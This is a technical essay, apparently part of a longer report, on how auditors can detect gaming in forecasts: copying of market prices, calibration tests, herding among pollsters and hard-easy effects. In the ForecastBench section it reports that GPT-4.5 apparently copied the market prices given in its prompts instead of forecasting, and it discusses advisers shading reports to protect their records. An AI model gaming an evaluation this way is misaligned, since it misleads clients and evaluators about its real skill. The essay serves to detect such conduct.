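The median absolute deviation can miss the disagreements that matter most. If an adviser copies the price on 60 questions and departs from it after careful research on the other 40, the median is zero. The match rate depends on rounding and on the cut-off, and Dominus found that widening the half-point cut-off raised the match rate steeply. An independent forecaster who rounds to whole percentages will often match a price of 99%, but an exact match with a price of 37.4% is much harder to attribute to chance.

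Even a forecast that exactly matches the market price has several possible explanations. Three advisers might all report 0.30 when the price is 0.30. The first did her own research and never saw the price. The second saw the price and sincerely believed he couldn't improve on it. The third believed 0.45 but reported 0.30 to protect her record. Only the third was gaming, but all three entries are identical. Observing more outcomes wouldn't distinguish them either, because forecasts that match the price are equally accurate whatever the reason for the match.

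### Whether the adviser adds anything

Scores are more informative than distances. For each question, the auditor subtracts the consensus's squared error from the adviser's,

(f − y)² − (c − y)²,

where f is the forecast, c the consensus and y the outcome. A negative average means that the adviser beat the consensus. Both forecasts face the same questions and the same surprises, so much of the luck cancels out. A perfect copier gets exactly zero.

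An adviser who loses this comparison may still have something to offer. Suppose the consensus is 0.60 and the best possible estimate is 0.70. A forecast of 0.70 improves the expected score by 0.01, a forecast of 0.80 ties with the consensus, and a forecast of 0.85 loses by 0.0125. The adviser who said 0.85 was right that the consensus was too low, and a client who moved part of the way towards that forecast would have done better than one who ignored it.

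Regressing outcomes on both forecasts shows how far the client should move. In the simplest version the two weights must add up to one, so the auditor looks for the mixture wf + (1 − w)c with the best Brier score. The answer is

w = average of (f − c)(y − c) ÷ average of (f − c)².

The weight is positive if events happened more often than the consensus implied when the adviser was above it, and less often when the adviser was below. It also has a simple relationship to the scores:

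w = ½(1 + A/V),

where A is the adviser's lead over the consensus in Brier score (negative if the adviser is behind) and V is the average squared deviation. Equal scores give a weight of one half. An adviser who copies the price and adds random noise falls behind by V on average, which gives a weight of zero. Between those two cases are advisers who score worse than the consensus but still know something that it doesn't.

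Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, prove a more general version of this relationship and use it to explain how a forecaster can be less accurate than a market and still make money by betting against it. In one of their examples, the price is 0.5, the true probability is 0.6 and the forecaster says 0.9. The forecast's expected Brier score is worse than the price's by 0.08, but buying at 0.5 is still profitable on average. Here w is 0.25, so a mix of 25% forecast and 75% price gives the true probability of 0.6.

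*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in a real system from Bridgewater AIA Labs, which combines several AI agents that search the news. The system was tested on 322 heavily traded prediction markets, with five forecast dates for each. Its Brier score was 0.126, worse than the market price's 0.111, but the best mixture of the two gave the system a weight of 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.47). On forecasts left out of the fitting, the mixture scored 0.106, better than either source alone. By the formula above, these figures imply a root-mean-square gap of about 21 points between the system and the price, so the system clearly wasn't copying the price.

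On 76 easier market questions from ForecastBench, the system beat the market price and received a weight of 0.87. But its score on those questions matches the score from a run in which it had access to the price. The forecast probably already included some of the market's information, so the price's low weight doesn't mean the price was useless.

If neither regression has an intercept, the weight w is the reciprocal of the shading factor b that the error regression estimates. A weight of 0.33 would therefore look like threefold exaggeration, but an honest forecaster who did independent research and ignored the price could easily produce the same figure. Alur and colleagues kept both weights between zero and one, as is common when the aim is a sensible mixture. An auditor looking for herding should remove that limit, because an adviser who halves every justified deviation should get a weight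 of 2.

The regression works worst on the advisers who most resemble copiers, because they deviate least from the consensus. With 122 questions, a consensus Brier score of 0.08 and typical deviations of 2 percentage points, the standard error of w is about 1.3, which is too large to distinguish a copier from an excellent forecaster. Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, likewise calls the coefficient too noisy for ranking forecasters. Vaticinus applied its own bias-corrected measure to 25 ForecastBench rounds and found that the information leading models add to a liquid market price is close to zero. Superforecasters added at least ten times as much in the one round with human data.

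Gu and colleagues found a more favourable result for AI on Kalshi and Polymarket, two large prediction markets. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all had slightly better Brier scores than the prices, with confidence intervals for the improvement just above zero. These were among the best of 18 models, so luck may have helped them. One version of GPT-5.5 scored slightly worse than the price, yet simulated bets on its forecasts returned 16.8%, assuming the bets wouldn't move the market. The two studies used different questions and measures, so both could be right.

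Real bets offer a similar test, since a forecaster who only repeats the market price earns nothing. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the startup FutureSearch made 6% on an initial $100,000 between June and September 2026 by betting where its AI's forecasts differed from Kalshi's prices. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because it covers only a few months of returns from one successful firm.

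### The ForecastBench dispute

In October 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released that February, was ahead of several newer models on ForecastBench's leaderboard for market questions. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger attributed this to copying in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, a post for the Forecasting Research Institute. The tournament version of the benchmark included a market price in the prompt. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices and differed from them by a median of half a percentage point, and 26 of its 122 forecasts matched the price exactly.

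Those numbers alone wouldn't prove copying, but it is hard to doubt because the model had no access to news and so had little chance of independently reaching the same figures as traders who did. Access to prices also hid much of AI's progress. The best models' Brier scores on market questions were improving by 0.036 a year without prices, but by only 0.015 a year with them.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-values for the difference in accuracy ran from 0.14 to 0.41, so the data couldn't rule out equal accuracy, though this doesn't show that the two were equal. The leading system, from Cassi AI, was the first AI to rank above the median superforecaster forecast on market questions. The institute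 warned that its human forecasts dated from 2024, that the comparison relied on extrapolation, and that the results fitted parity better than AI superiority.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied eight days later in *Not So Fast*. It objected that the superforecasters had mostly worked alone in July 2024, with little chance to update, whereas they normally forecast in teams and revise as news arrives. It also complained that nobody had checked whether the top AI systems were forecasting independently or just processing market prices.

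As evidence, Good Judgment cited a *Financial Times* test on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market but didn't beat it. According to its explanation of one forecast, the system had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Good Judgment added that superforecasters beat the market in September 2025 by staying at 100% for a rate cut while the market was in the low 90s. That example shows very little, because a price of 92% would have scored 0.0064 on the question, leaving even a perfect forecast almost no room to improve.

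Dominus took up the copying question in August. On market questions, ForecastBench's adjusted score is a forecaster's Brier score minus that of the market price on the day the forecasts are due. The benchmark then converts this into the published index,

100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + C)),

where C is the market's average Brier score, then 0.0769. Submitting the price from the due date would give an adjusted score of zero and an index of 72.26. The older price in the prompt was less accurate by 0.0076, which brings the copier's index down to 70.93. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 did no better than that. Superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6.

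These levels change as more questions settle. The superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 to 75.6 in four months because C rose, although none of their forecasts had changed. An entry can be compared with the copier's score only if both are calculated for the same date.

Dominus also tested the 527 entries with at least 50 settled market questions, resampling each entry's questions 2,000 times to estimate how much its average might vary by chance. After correction for the number of tests, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. The adjusted scores use the market price on the due date, although Dominus describes the comparison as being with the older price that forecasters saw. A forecaster who copied that older price exactly would therefore score 0.0076 worse than the market. Some of the 442 may only have repeated the older price, while others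 changed a good price for the worse.

Without the correction, two entries beat the market, Cassi's system by 0.0220 (95% interval 0.0055 to 0.0403) and the superforecaster median by 0.0173 (0.0016 to 0.0354). Dominus argues that these two don't need the correction because other people had named them before the analysis. The argument is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human reference point, though they had only 57 settled market questions. It is less convincing for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out because it had scored so well on largely the same questions. Questions that settled after July would be a fairer test.

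The superforecasters could see market prices too. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Any doubt that copying casts on the AI scores therefore applies to some extent to the human scores. But both leading entries scored about five points above what copying would have earned, so unless they were lucky, copying can't fully explain either score.

The institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results appear to be public as of early December. Metaculus has more recent human forecasts. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily produce. The gap was about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Good Judgment had said that Metaculus's professionals were winning "by a large margin", but that is no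 longer true. The new result doesn't show how much either team relied on other people's forecasts.

### The same questions with and without the price

An auditor can measure how much an AI adviser depends on the consensus by running it with and without access to the consensus, as suggested at the end of the previous section. ForecastBench does this by running its baseline models with and without the market price. Because each pair of runs uses the same questions, the comparison does not need to be adjusted for question difficulty.

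Dominus analysed 2,916 matched pairs from 30 of these runs. Seeing the price improved the index by a median of 15.66 points per run, and 29 of the 30 runs improved. The models depended heavily on the price, but they still scored below the copier, so their changes to it lowered their scores on average.

An adviser whose forecasts improve a lot when given the market price may still have information to add. Alur and colleagues ran their forecaster on ForecastBench's market questions with and without news searches, and with and without the price. Adding the price improved the Brier score from 0.116 to 0.103 without searches and from 0.085 to 0.075 with them, a gain of 11% to 12% in each case. But the price alone scored 0.096, so only the version that searched the news beat it. An auditor should compare the adviser's final score with the score of the price alone, as well as with the adviser's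 score without the price.

The auditor can also measure how much the price moves an adviser's forecasts before any question settles. Let f₀ be the forecast without the price c, and f₁ the forecast with it. The auditor regresses f₁ − f₀ on c − f₀. The slope is 0 if the adviser ignored the price and 1 if they copied it. For example, an adviser who says 0.40 without the price and 0.64 after seeing a price of 0.70 has moved 80% of the way to the price.

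Whether moving 80% of the way to the price is too far depends on how good the adviser's own forecasts are. The auditor can get a benchmark by running the outcome regression on forecasts the adviser made without seeing the price. If the best mixture gives the price a weight of two thirds, as it did for Alur and colleagues on liquid markets, then an adviser who moves two thirds of the way is learning sensibly, but one who moves 95% of the way is discarding useful information.

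Random variation can exaggerate this pull, just as it does in the revision test. An AI system often gives different answers when run twice on the same question, so its forecasts can seem to move towards the price even if it ignores the price. Averaging several runs for each condition reduces the problem. Alur and colleagues found that accuracy improved sharply from one run to five, and they settled on ten.

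It's also hard to hide the market price from a system that can search the web. Alur and colleagues blocked the largest prediction markets' sites, but a news article may still quote the odds. The problem is worse with human advisers, who can't forget a price they have already seen. An auditor would have to randomly assign questions or advisers to the two conditions, which takes many more forecasts.

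### Which price the forecast follows

Changes in the market price give the auditor another way to investigate copying without access to the adviser's methods. Suppose a prompt shows a price of 40%, and the price has risen to 55% by the time the forecast is due ten days later. An adviser who copies the price in the prompt will say 40%, while one who copies the latest price will say 55%. An adviser working from the news could say either, or something quite different.

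The auditor can select questions on which the price moved and regress f − c_old on c_new − c_old. A slope near 0 means the forecasts stayed with the old price, and a slope near 1 means they followed the new one. Questions with a steady price cannot separate the two explanations because both predict the same forecast.

A forecast that stays at the old price after the market moves is the stronger sign of copying. GPT-4.5's 26 exact matches were with the old prices in its prompts. Bastani and colleagues point out that copying an up-to-date price would have scored better. Following the new price is more ambiguous, because the news that moved the market could also have changed an independent forecaster's mind. Dominus found six leading anonymous entries, or groups of entries, whose forecasts were within half a point of the market price 41% to 67% of the time. Their makers hadn't published their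 prompts, so the matches could come from copying a price in the prompt, looking up the latest price or independent agreement.

An honest adviser can also leave a forecast unchanged because the market has overreacted. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures prices shifted towards an end to the Federal Reserve's interest rate rises. Good Judgment says its superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and they were right. On that question, they would have seemed to be repeating an old price. Across many questions, a copier should stay close to the old price whether or not the market's move was justified, while a skilled adviser should be better at distinguishing justified moves from overreactions.

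If the adviser is an AI system, an auditor could remove most of the ambiguity by randomly changing the price in the prompt, say from 40% to 43%. The news would be the same in both versions, so if the average forecast rose by three points, the price change must have caused it.

### Too little spread among forecasters

Copying within a group can make its members agree too closely, but it is hard to know how much disagreement to expect. Stock analysts share so much information that their forecasts have no natural minimum spread. *Experts' earning forecasts* found that the spread of analysts' forecasts was three to ten times smaller than their typical error, but this doesn't prove copying.

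Opinion polls have a natural minimum spread because each one questions a different random sample of people. In a tied two-candidate race, a simple random sample of n voters gives a lead with a standard deviation of 1/√n. For 863 voters, the average sample size in American swing-state polls in 2024, that is 3.4 percentage points. Differences between polling methods should only increase the spread. If the polls are closer together than sampling error allows, something other than the voters' answers must be reducing the spread.

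Before the 2024 presidential election, the forecaster Nate Silver used this test to accuse pollsters of herding, and NBC10 Boston's *A lot of state poll results show ties* (2024) reported a similar analysis of 321 polls in the seven swing states. In a tied race, about 11% of polls should show an exact tie after rounding and about 10% should show a lead of more than 5 points. Of the 321 polls, 21% showed a tie and only nine (3%) showed a lead that large, more than four standard deviations below the expected count of about 32. In Pennsylvania, 20 of 59 polls showed an exact tie.

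The weakness of this test is that it assumes pollsters report raw results from simple random samples. They weight the answers, often by how people voted last time, so that the sample resembles the expected electorate. This narrows the spread of results without any copying. If a sample happens to contain too many past Republican voters, for example, weighting reduces their influence and pulls the result back.

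Wang (2024) demonstrated this in *Herding, or judgment?* with 10,000 simulated polls. The electorate was 45% Democratic-leaning, 45% Republican-leaning and 10% independent, and these groups voted Democratic with probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5. Weighting each sample to the correct mix removes the chance variation between groups, leaving only the variation within them. The variance of a single vote falls from 0.25 to 0.106, so the spread of the polls falls by about 35%. For samples of 863 people, the minimum spread drops from 3.4 points to about 2.2.

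That is close to what happened in 2024. *An Evaluation of the 2024 General Election Polls* (Pasek, Mercer and colleagues, 2025), a report for the American polling profession's main association, measured the spread of presidential polls within battleground states during the last two weeks of the campaign. The spread averaged 2.3 points, down from 3.3 in 2020 and 3.5 in 2016. In a tied race, polls with a spread of 2.2 points would show a tie about 18% of the time and a lead of more than 5 points about 1% of the time. NBC's figures of 21% and 3% look less suspicious beside these. Wang's electorate is invented, but its weighting effect is large enough to account for most of the missing spread.

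Pasek and colleagues also tested the explanation on real data. They obtained respondents' individual answers from polling firms and applied their own standard weights, based on demographics and votes in 2020. These weights brought the results closer together, and the remaining spread was generally similar to the spread with the firms' own weights. Because every sample was weighted by the same procedure, no firm could have influenced the outcome by looking at its competitors. But the firms volunteered their data, and a firm that had adjusted its results to match others would have had good reason to withhold its data.

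This also does not rule out herding through the choice of weights. According to the NBC analysis, reasonable weighting decisions can move a poll by as much as 8 points. A pollster with a surprising result could try several defensible weighting schemes and publish the result closest to other polls. The published poll would look no different from one whose pollster had fixed the weights in advance.

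Pasek and colleagues tested for copying by timing, much like the comparison between old and new market prices. They measured each poll's distance from the average of other polls in the seven days before its release and in the seven days after. A firm that copies should publish polls closer to the earlier average, because it couldn't have seen the later polls. They found no significant difference overall. Only one firm's polls were significantly closer to the earlier average, which could easily be chance when many firms are tested.

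They concluded that similar methods were the main reason for the close agreement. The evidence from weighting supports that conclusion better than the timing test does, because public opinion barely moved during the campaign. If firms had all pulled their results towards the same steady average, their polls would have been as close to later polls as to earlier ones.

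## Calibration broken down by question difficulty

Tests based on deviations from a consensus don't work on the many questions that lack one. Calibration tests use only the adviser's probabilities and the outcomes, so an auditor can run them on any record of yes/no questions. But an adviser can be well calibrated overall and still be badly wrong on the hard questions, which are often the ones clients pay to have answered, so the auditor has to check hard and easy questions separately.

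### Testing calibration

The simplest check is to group forecasts by stated probability and count how many of the events happened. Of 50 events forecast at 70%, about 35 should happen, with a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 3.2. Counts from 29 to 41 are within the usual 95% range, so a count of 30 would be little evidence of miscalibration. An auditor who checks ten groups this way has about a 40% chance of finding at least one outside its range, even if the adviser is honest.

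The Hosmer–Lemeshow test avoids that problem by combining the gaps from all the groups, usually ten, into one statistic. *Non-parametric inference on calibration of predicted risks* (2023) notes that critics object to the test because its result depends on an arbitrary number of groups. *Calibration*, a paper on medical prediction models, advises against using the test.

The statistician David Spiegelhalter published a test in 1986 that needs no groups. If a forecast f is calibrated, its squared error should average f(1 − f). Because the outcome y is 1 or 0, the excess over that average simplifies to

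(y − f)² − f(1 − f) = (y − f)(1 − 2f).

Spiegelhalter's z adds up these excesses and divides by the standard deviation that the sum would have under perfect calibration:

z = Σ(y − f)(1 − 2f) / √[Σ(1 − 2f)² f(1 − f)].

For calibrated forecasts on independent questions, z falls between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time. A positive z means the Brier score is worse than the stated probabilities imply, usually because those probabilities are too extreme. If 80 of 100 events forecast at 90% happen, the numerator is 8, the denominator is 2.4 and z is 3.3. *Spiegelhalter's Z-test*, from calzone, reports a simulation in which the test wrongly rejected calibrated forecasts 4.9% of the time at the 5% level.

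The statistic can miss a constant bias. Suppose an adviser overstates every probability by 5 points. Then 85 of 100 events forecast at 90% happen, and 5 of 100 events forecast at 10% happen. The first group adds 4 to the numerator and the second subtracts 4, so z is zero. Forecasts of exactly 50% don't affect z at all.

Logistic recalibration can find both kinds of error. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of f/(1 − f), and fits the line

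log-odds of the event = α + β × log-odds of the forecast.

An honest adviser should have an intercept α of 0 and a slope β of 1. The intercept determines how often events forecast at 50% happen, because the log-odds of 50% are zero. If α is −0.5, they happen 38% of the time. The slope is below 1 when the adviser's probabilities are too extreme and above 1 when they are too close to 50%. With an intercept of 0 and a slope of 0.5, events forecast at 90% happen 75% of the time.

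The slope measures exaggeration relative to 0.5, not to the consensus, so it can catch the contestant who believed 0.8 but reported 0.95. If she regularly did this, and also reported 0.05 when she believed 0.2, her slope would be about 0.47. Forecasts of exactly 0 or 1 have infinite log-odds, so the auditor has to replace them with something like 0.001 and 0.999, and a single miss at that level can dominate the fit.

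### What good calibration leaves out

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into three parts. Group the N forecasts by stated probability. Let n be the number of forecasts in a group, f their stated probability, o the share of the group's events that happened, and ō the share across all questions. Then

Brier score = (1/N)Σn(f − o)² − (1/N)Σn(o − ō)² + ō(1 − ō).

The term (1/N)Σn(f − o)² is the calibration error. The term (1/N)Σn(o − ō)² is the resolution, which is large when the adviser's groups separate events that happen from events that don't. The remaining term, ō(1 − ō), is the base uncertainty, which depends only on the questions. The split is exact if all the forecasts in each group are the same and approximate if they vary.

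In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) applied the split to AI forecasts on 1,499 questions. About 29.2% of the events happened, so the base uncertainty was 0.207. GPT-5 had a calibration error of 0.018 and a resolution of 0.076, for a Brier score of 0.149. GPT-5 Mini was slightly better calibrated, at 0.015, but its resolution was lower, at 0.067, and its Brier score was worse, at 0.155. A client who chose between them on calibration alone would have picked GPT-5 Mini, the less informative model.

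Someone who said 29.2% every time would have had no calibration error, but also no resolution, and a Brier score of 0.207.

Paleka and colleagues give an example in which 100 cardinals enter a conclave and one becomes pope. A forecaster who gives each of them a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, since one event in a hundred happens. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to each of the others. Her calibration looks worse, because one in five of her 10% forecasts came true and none of her 0.5% forecasts did. But her Brier score is better, at 0.0085 against 0.0099 for the base-rate forecaster, because her calibration error adds only about 0.0005 to the score while her resolution lowers it by 0.0019.

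Part of her calibration error comes from judging her on a single conclave. If front-runners like these won about half of all conclaves, her 10% forecasts would be well calibrated in the long run. The base-rate forecaster would still have told clients nothing about who was likely to win.

Forecasting base rates isn't necessarily gaming, because an adviser may honestly know nothing more. It is gaming if the adviser does know more and holds it back to protect a calibration curve. Calibration tests alone can't distinguish the two. (An adviser may not even need to know the base rates to look calibrated, a problem that a later section takes up.)

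### Errors that cancel

A calibration curve that pools all questions can hide large errors. Suppose an adviser makes 220 forecasts of 90%. Of these, 150 are on easy questions, where the events happen 97% of the time, and 70 are on hard questions, where they happen 75% of the time. The expected number of events is 145.5 + 52.5 = 198, which is exactly 90% of 220.

At these rates, Spiegelhalter's z is zero for the pooled questions, but +4.2 for the hard questions and −2.9 for the easy ones. The adviser is overconfident on the hard questions and underconfident on the easy ones, and the two errors cancel in the pooled statistic. A client who asks only hard questions will hear 90% when the real chance is 75%.

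An adviser can also use this to repair a bad curve. In the 70 hard forecasts alone, events given a 90% chance happened 75% of the time, which is 10.5 fewer events than forecast. The adviser can then find near-certain events, with a real chance of 97%, and forecast 90% for those too. Each one adds a surplus of 0.07 events on average, so 150 of them make up the shortfall.

Adding the easy forecasts also improves the average Brier score, from 0.21 for the hard forecasts alone to 0.09, because the easy ones average 0.034. Honest forecasts of 97% on the easy questions would have lowered the overall average slightly further, to about 0.087, so making the curve look perfect at 90% worsens the adviser's score very little.

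Adding easy questions would make the adviser look better calibrated, even if the forecasts on them were honest, without improving the advice on hard questions. The curve would still show that events given a 90% chance happened 75% of the time, but the average calibration error would fall from 0.0225 to 0.0072, and z from 4.2 to about 3.0.

### Deciding which questions were hard

The auditor needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't bias the test. Under the shared null hypothesis, an honest adviser's errors should average zero in any group of questions defined by what the adviser knew when forecasting, so the measure should use only that information. A market price c that the adviser could see qualifies, and c(1 − c) is a natural measure of uncertainty, highest when the price is 50%. The auditor should fix the cut-offs before looking at any outcomes, perhaps counting questions priced from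 20% to 80% as hard.

Sorting questions by prices the adviser couldn't see can produce a false alarm. An honest adviser might have made the 220 forecasts of 90% with no way to tell the two groups of questions apart, while traders with fresher news priced one group at about 97% and the other at about 75%. Sorting by those prices would make the adviser look overconfident on hard questions, even though 90% was the right forecast given what the adviser knew. The auditor would have found a gap in the adviser's knowledge, which may matter to a client but isn't gaming.

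Consensus uncertainty also measures only one kind of difficulty. A coin toss is as uncertain as a question can be, yet anyone can forecast it correctly at 50%. Bosse and colleagues distinguish the difficulty of finding relevant information from that of judging it well. Raters who don't know the outcome or the adviser's forecast can assess both by reading the question.

Ratings are also the obvious choice for questions without a market price. Bosse and colleagues had a simple AI forecaster estimate the probability of each event, to check whether the question was trivial. An auditor could sort questions using a similar estimate, as long as it came from a system other than the one under audit. Some benchmarks already label their questions by difficulty. FutureX, for example, sorts its weekly questions into four levels, according to *Evolving with Open Worlds* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026).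 Such labels are safe to use if the organisers assign them before the questions settle.

The adviser's own errors are never a safe measure of question difficulty, because if "hard" means the questions the adviser got wrong, even an honest adviser will look overconfident on them.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Sorting by outcome causes a similar problem that is easier to overlook. Suppose each of 100 events has a 20% chance and an honest adviser says so every time. About 20 of them happen. If a client reviews only those 20, the honest adviser appears 80 points too low on each, while a rival who always said 90% appears only 10 points too low. The rival appears more accurate because the review leaves out about 80 false alarms.

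Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this in *Forecaster's Dilemma* with a simulated quantity that had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One forecaster knew the predictable part of the quantity, which accounted for a third of its variance, and made the best possible use of it. An "extremist" had the same information but added 2.5 to every forecast. The table gives their average absolute errors.

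| Forecaster | All cases | Highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The ranking reverses because extreme outcomes usually involve a lot of luck. In this simulation, the best possible forecasts average only one third of the eventual outcome, so they average 0.7 when the outcome is 2.1. The problem fades as events become more predictable. When Lerch and colleagues gave forecasters a strong enough signal, the honest one came out ahead even on extreme outcomes.

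An honest forecaster will look bad whenever people pay attention only after a disaster. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter over the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Prosecutors had accused the scientists of failing to warn the public. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

An adviser who expects this kind of scrutiny has a reason to exaggerate. If clients give k times as much weight to the score when an event happens, an adviser who believes p gets the best expected score by reporting

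kp / (kp + 1 − p).

If the event occurring gets triple weight, a forecaster who believes its probability is 20% will report 43%. Any weighting that depends on the outcome distorts reports in this way, even if the underlying score is proper. Hoga and Lehmann point out that impatience works the same way, because an impatient forecaster gives more weight to outcomes that bring an early reward.

*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) cites studies from 2024 and 2026 that made this mistake by scoring forecasts only when an extreme event had occurred. *Beyond the record* (2026) shows that, under this scoring, raising the threshold for "extreme" makes even an ideal forecast appear to underpredict by more and more. A growing gap therefore doesn't prove that a weather model fails on extremes.

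The remedy is to keep every case and group the forecasts by their predicted value. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, illustrates this with supermarket sales. If a shop looks only at products that sold nothing on a given day, the forecasts will be too high on average, because none can be negative. If it looks at all products forecast to sell five units, good forecasts will be right on average.

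Lerch and colleagues also recommend scores that emphasise extreme values without discarding the other cases. One such score is based on the probability the forecaster gave, in every case, to exceeding each high threshold, so false alarms worsen an extremist's score. In the simulation, this score was 0.018 for the best possible forecaster and 0.575 for the extremist (lower is better).

Outcomes can also affect which questions are in the record. A question about whether something will happen by 2030 can settle "yes" in 2026, but often can't settle "no" until 2030. A record collected in 2026 will therefore contain too many events that happened. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, proposes keeping only the questions whose scheduled settlement date has passed, whether they settled early or not.

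Lehmann tested this on 2,018 events from Metaculus. Only 35 had settled before a scheduled date that was still in the future, but including them raised the observed frequency of events for given forecasts by 1.47 percentage points, so even perfect forecasts would have looked too low. The filter removes this bias, but it requires discarding some settled questions or waiting longer for results. It doesn't solve the forecaster's dilemma, because a client can still pick out the disasters from a properly filtered record.

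### Overconfidence on hard questions

Even with a fair measure of difficulty, an auditor should expect many advisers to look overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect. They have mostly studied it with general-knowledge questions, such as whether Finland or Zambia has the larger population. People choose between two answers and say how confident they are, from 50% to 100%. Early research found overconfidence on sets of questions that people answered correctly less than about 75% of the time, and underconfidence on easier sets.

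Many psychologists took this effect as evidence of biased thinking. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, argued that much of the effect came from how researchers measured it. One problem is that researchers used the share of correct answers to measure both difficulty and overconfidence. Suppose four groups all have a true accuracy of 75% and an average confidence of 75%. By chance, two groups get 80% of answers right and two get 70%. The groups that scored 70% now look overconfident on a "hard" test, and the others look underconfident on an "easy" one, although none of them is biased.

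The limits of the scale create another problem. Errors in expressing confidence can only raise a true confidence of 50% and only lower one of 100%. An adviser facing an even chance might waver and say 60% for one side or the other. Over many such questions, the adviser will be right half the time and look 10 points overconfident. On a question with a 98% chance, the same wavering will mostly lower the stated confidence.

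Confidence and accuracy are also imperfectly correlated, so question sets with unusually low accuracy tend to have confidence that isn't quite as low, which again looks like overconfidence.

Juslin and colleagues reviewed earlier studies and found that the hard-easy effect almost disappeared when they corrected for the double use of accuracy and the limits of the scale. Their review covered quizzes, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be among professional forecasters. Merkle (2009) concluded from a mathematical analysis in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence* that all types of judges show the effect in almost all cases. If so, finding it in an adviser's record is very weak evidence of gaming.

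A market price doesn't depend on the adviser's results, so using it to measure difficulty avoids using accuracy twice. It doesn't remove the effect of random error near the ends of the scale. The choice of questions also matters, since Juslin and colleagues found that people's calibration differed between questions researchers had picked and representative samples, even at the same difficulty. An auditor who builds a set of hard questions from memorable surprises will make everyone look overconfident.

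### Comparing forecasters on the same questions

The best way to allow for these artefacts is to calculate the same breakdown for other forecasters who answered the same questions. If they are honest and about as noisy as the adviser, they should show a similar hard-easy effect. Any difference beyond that is evidence against the adviser.

The auditor starts by testing the adviser alone. For the 220 forecasts of 90%, the stated probability is 15 points too high on the hard questions and 7 points too low on the easy ones, a difference of 22 points. For an honest adviser, the standard error of that difference is √(0.09/70 + 0.09/150), or about 4.3 points. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, but the hard-easy effect still could.

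Suppose that other forecasters gave the same events average probabilities of 85% on the hard questions and 91% on the easy ones.

| | Hard questions (70) | Easy questions (150) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's average error | +15 points | −7 points | 22 points |
| Other forecasters' average error | +10 points | −6 points | 16 points |
| Adviser minus others | +5 points | −1 point | 6 points |

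The others share most of the adviser's pattern, and only 6 points need a further explanation. To test those 6 points, the auditor subtracts the others' error from the adviser's on each question, averages the differences separately for hard and easy questions, and compares the two averages. If the differences have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error is about 2.9 points, and the 6-point excess is just over two standard errors from zero.

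When the forecasts cover a range of probabilities, the auditor can fit separate recalibration slopes for easy and hard questions, then test whether the adviser's slope falls more from easy to hard questions than the other forecasters' slopes do. Because all the forecasters face the same outcomes, the standard errors must allow for correlated errors within each question.

The auditor should require the adviser's own error on hard questions to be significant, as it is here, as well as different from other forecasters' error. If the adviser and the others forecast the same outcomes, subtracting one error from the other cancels the outcomes and leaves only the difference in their stated probabilities. An adviser with better information may rightly be more confident than everyone else on hard questions, and would then show a positive difference despite being perfectly calibrated.

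If no individual forecasts are available, the auditor can use the consensus as the comparison, but it tends to be less noisy than any one person's forecasts and so should show less of the hard-easy effect. It is also a poor choice if the auditor has used the same prices to sort the questions by difficulty. Some prices will be close to 50% partly because of error, and sorting will put those questions in the hard group, where the consensus will then look underconfident. Sorting by blind ratings avoids this problem.

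In Bosse and colleagues' test of AI forecasting, every model's average forecast was between 37% and 42%, although only 29.2% of the events happened. Many of the questions asked whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within about three months, and the answer was almost always no. It is more likely that the models all failed to allow for bureaucratic delay than that every developer was gaming the record. An auditor who saw only one model's record might instead suspect its developer of exaggerating the chance of newsworthy events. Comparing the models still can't rule out a bias that every developer had the same incentive to adopt.

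## Calibration and revisions by forecast horizon

Most questions get easier as their settlement dates approach, so an adviser can improve a record without becoming more skilled by forecasting later. Suppose the question is whether two fair coins, tossed one after the other, will both land heads. Before any toss, the honest forecast is 25%, with an expected Brier score of 0.1875. After one toss, the honest forecast is either 50% or 0%, and the expected score averages 0.125. After both tosses, the expected score is zero.

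An adviser can make their record look better by answering mostly questions that are about to settle, or by revising at the last minute if only the final forecast counts. Errors in long-range forecasts don't show until those questions settle. If a firm starts selling five-year forecasts in January, its record that December will include only horizons under a year. Clients may trust the firm because of that record, years before anyone can score the forecasts they are paying for.

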